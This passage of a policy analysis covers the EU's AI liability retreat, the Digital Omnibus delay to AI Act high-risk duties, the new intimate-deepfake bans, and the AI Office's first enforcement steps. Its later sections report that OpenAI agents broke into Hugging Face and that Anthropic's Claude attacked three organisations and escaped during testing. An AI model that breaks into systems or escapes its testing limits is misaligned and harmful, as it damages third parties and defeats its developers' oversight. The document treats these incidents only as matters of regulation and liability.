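The investment half of the pivot may have been mostly talk, since Warso and Keseru searched for the private €150 billion and could not find it. Open Future makes a similar point about the Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals and strategies that the Commission published in June 2026. Its headline figures include an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. Most of these are again targets for mobilising money, and the main public source would be a fund in the next multiannual budget, which is still unsettled. This criticism of the investment is convincing, but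 it doesn't show whether the EU deregulated. Withdrawing a proposal requires no funding, so the Commission could move much faster on the rules than on the investment.

### The Commission's answer

The Commission denies that it abandoned people harmed by AI, but it has justified the withdrawal in different ways. On the day of the April plan, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told MEPs that the directive would not have created uniform rules because each country would have applied it differently. Kroet (2025) quotes her as saying she preferred regulations, which bind every member state directly. This is a good argument for replacing the directive with a regulation, as a study for Parliament had recommended in September 2024, but the Commission has not proposed one.

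By October 2026 the Commission was putting more of the blame on governments. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council". His account matches the reports from 2024. Síkela added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

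He was answering new demands for a liability law. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive would be of little use to a business in that position because it excludes damage to property used commercially. Van Sparrentak wants a new law that would apply even while a company is still building and testing a model. Stanciuc notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can launch cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

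Virkkunen takes much the same position. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that at the Dublin summit that month she repeatedly said the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the Act, objects that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Virkkunen's position also depends on how much of the Act is in force, and by then the Digital Omnibus on AI had delayed a core part of it.

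## What happened to the AI Act

In April 2025 the European Commission wanted to make the AI Act easier to follow and had not proposed changing it. In the fifth chapter of its AI Continent Action Plan, it promised an AI Act Service Desk from July, where a team in its AI Office would answer companies' questions for free. It also opened a consultation on where the Act was causing trouble, partly to prepare for "possible simplification". It wrote that the EU should in principle "first gain experience" with the rules before considering new AI laws, and it promised to have supporting measures ready before each set of duties began.

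The Service Desk opened in October, three months late. The more important supporting measures took much longer. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before its largest part had applied.

### The calls for a pause

The duties for high-risk systems depend heavily on technical standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would explain how to measure it. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the law itself, and regulators may disagree with its interpretation. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the standards, were due to finish in April 2025, but that year they postponed completion to 2026.

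In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause to the Act. In a letter on 3 July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Warso and Keseru linked this letter to the €150 billion pledge. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that there would be no pause. Virkkunen had been less categorical in June, when she said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late.

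In September Draghi also called for a pause on the high-risk rules. On 18 November France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay, and the next day the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on the standards. Annex III duties would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support existed, and Annex I duties after 12 months. Without that confirmation, the Annex III duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept those two dates. If the standards had been ready on 1 January 2027, the Annex III duties could have begun that July under the Commission's version, five months earlier than under the final law.

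Fixed dates make planning easier because companies no longer have to guess when the Commission will declare the standards ready. But companies now get the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, or the EU will face calls for a second postponement.

Parliament settled its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). Negotiators expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the products in Annex I (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the changes after that were mainly technical (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

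### The new timetable

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
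| Bans on intimate deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes" for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III systems get 16 extra months and Annex I systems get 12. Some summaries wrongly give 2 August 2026 as the old date for Annex I as well, which makes its delay look like 24 months.

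### A company that sells recruitment software

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have a high-risk product, because Annex III covers recruitment. The company has until 2 December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Its customers also don't have to tell applicants until then that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them.

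Some rules already apply. The software may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices. The Act has banned this in the workplace since February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. Any chatbot that interviews applicants has had to identify itself as AI since August 2026. The company must also help its staff understand the AI they work with. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions about applicants, and discrimination law applies whether a person or a program ranks them.

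The omnibus now also lets the company process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, provided that it protects the data and deletes it afterwards.

The engineer from the previous section, whom an AI system rejected because of faulty training data, is worse off. The Act's data checks are not yet compulsory, so she cannot complain to a regulator that the provider skipped them.

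High-risk systems that go on sale before the new start date may never have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches its software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years without complying. If it sells to public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 in any case. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to another 16 months' worth of products. Frequent updates should end many of these exemptions, though software companies will have a reason to argue that each update is minor.

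### What the omnibus loosened

Machinery makers got the largest change in substance. The omnibus moves AI in machines from the Act's direct high-risk regime to the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements closely, machinery makers will mainly save paperwork.

For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing safety law gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's duties there. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", the kind of AI that can make a product high-risk. A feature that only adds convenience no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger someone.

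Smaller companies get simpler paperwork and, in some cases, lower fines. The omnibus extends several concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 employees. Under the original Act, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could have been fined up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules, because the limit was €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever was higher. The limit is now the lower of the two, which for that company is €3 million.

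The Act also used to require companies to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Now they only have to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The original duty had applied since February 2025, so it is an exception to the claim in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide with the same title as the law, that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

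The Commission had proposed going further by dropping the literacy duty for companies and leaving governments to encourage training. It also proposed that companies should no longer have to register Annex III systems in the EU's public database if they judge them not to be high-risk. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities objected to both ideas. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker literacy duty. They also kept the registration requirement, with a shorter form, so the public can still see which companies have exempted themselves.

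### What it added

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

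The bans apply to far more than apps built to "undress" people. A provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks the law if users can predictably get such material from it and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Lawmakers thus created a new duty for AI companies in the same law that postponed many others.

The omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office more power over finished products. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect business premises in the EU, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

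The Office may struggle to use all these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

Lawmakers kept most of the Act's substance. Annex III lists the same high-risk uses, and the main requirements for high-risk systems are unchanged apart from the concessions for smaller companies. The original bans and the duties for general-purpose models also remain in place.

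### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union blame late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities in the law's introductory clauses. The evidence supports them, since by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for enforcing the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites this figure from a briefing by Parliament's research service. In many countries, a company with a question about its high-risk system might therefore not have known whom to ask.

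But the Commission was responsible for some of the delay it cited. It had promised in April 2025 to have the supporting measures ready in time, and the Act allowed it to write its own technical specifications if the standards were late. Late standards also cannot explain why the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 but proposed one in November, since everyone involved knew in July that the standards were behind schedule.

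The competitiveness agenda explains more of that reversal. By November the Commission had Draghi's request and the support of the EU's two largest economies, and it had promised to cut companies' administrative burden. The agenda also explains changes unrelated to standards, such as the weaker literacy duty and the lower fines for mid-sized companies.

Industry pressure clearly mattered too, but companies got only part of what they asked for. They wanted a two-year delay to the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and got a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems only.

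That last refusal is also the best evidence against American pressure as the main cause. In April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to object to its planned code of practice for general-purpose models, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If the EU had mainly wanted to please the US government, it would have started with the rules for general-purpose models, because most of the leading developers are American. Instead it delayed the high-risk rules, which heavily affect European makers of machines, medical devices and business software. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen its digital laws in general.

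In November 2025, 127 civil society groups, including trade unions, called the Commission's digital plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their criticism also covered changes to data protection law that the Commission was preparing at the same time. On the AI Act, critics argued that the delay would leave people exposed in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and that it rewarded companies that had not prepared.

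Defenders of the delay reply that it leaves the level of protection as it was, and that enforcing the rules without standards would have raised companies' costs without making their systems reliably safer. The main requirements have barely changed, but people who apply for a job or a loan before December 2027 lose protection, and so does anyone who later encounters a system that the delay has exempted. It is hard to say how much they lose, because many governments were unprepared to enforce the rules in August 2026 anyway. The delay also reduces the pressure on those governments to get ready.

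### General-purpose models and the first enforcement

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

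The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow it can show more simply that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

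For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

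The first cases had already arisen. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

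On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as the end of a "very cooperative" period. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some.

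In September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause a year earlier, told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Regnier's claim about enforcement was fair for general-purpose models but wrong for the Act as a whole, because the high-risk duties were still more than a year away.

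By October the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). It has not fined any model provider so far.

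The Commission may also have trouble proving that the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the exemption reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's rules for the most advanced models will be weakest during development, when companies first find out what their models can do.
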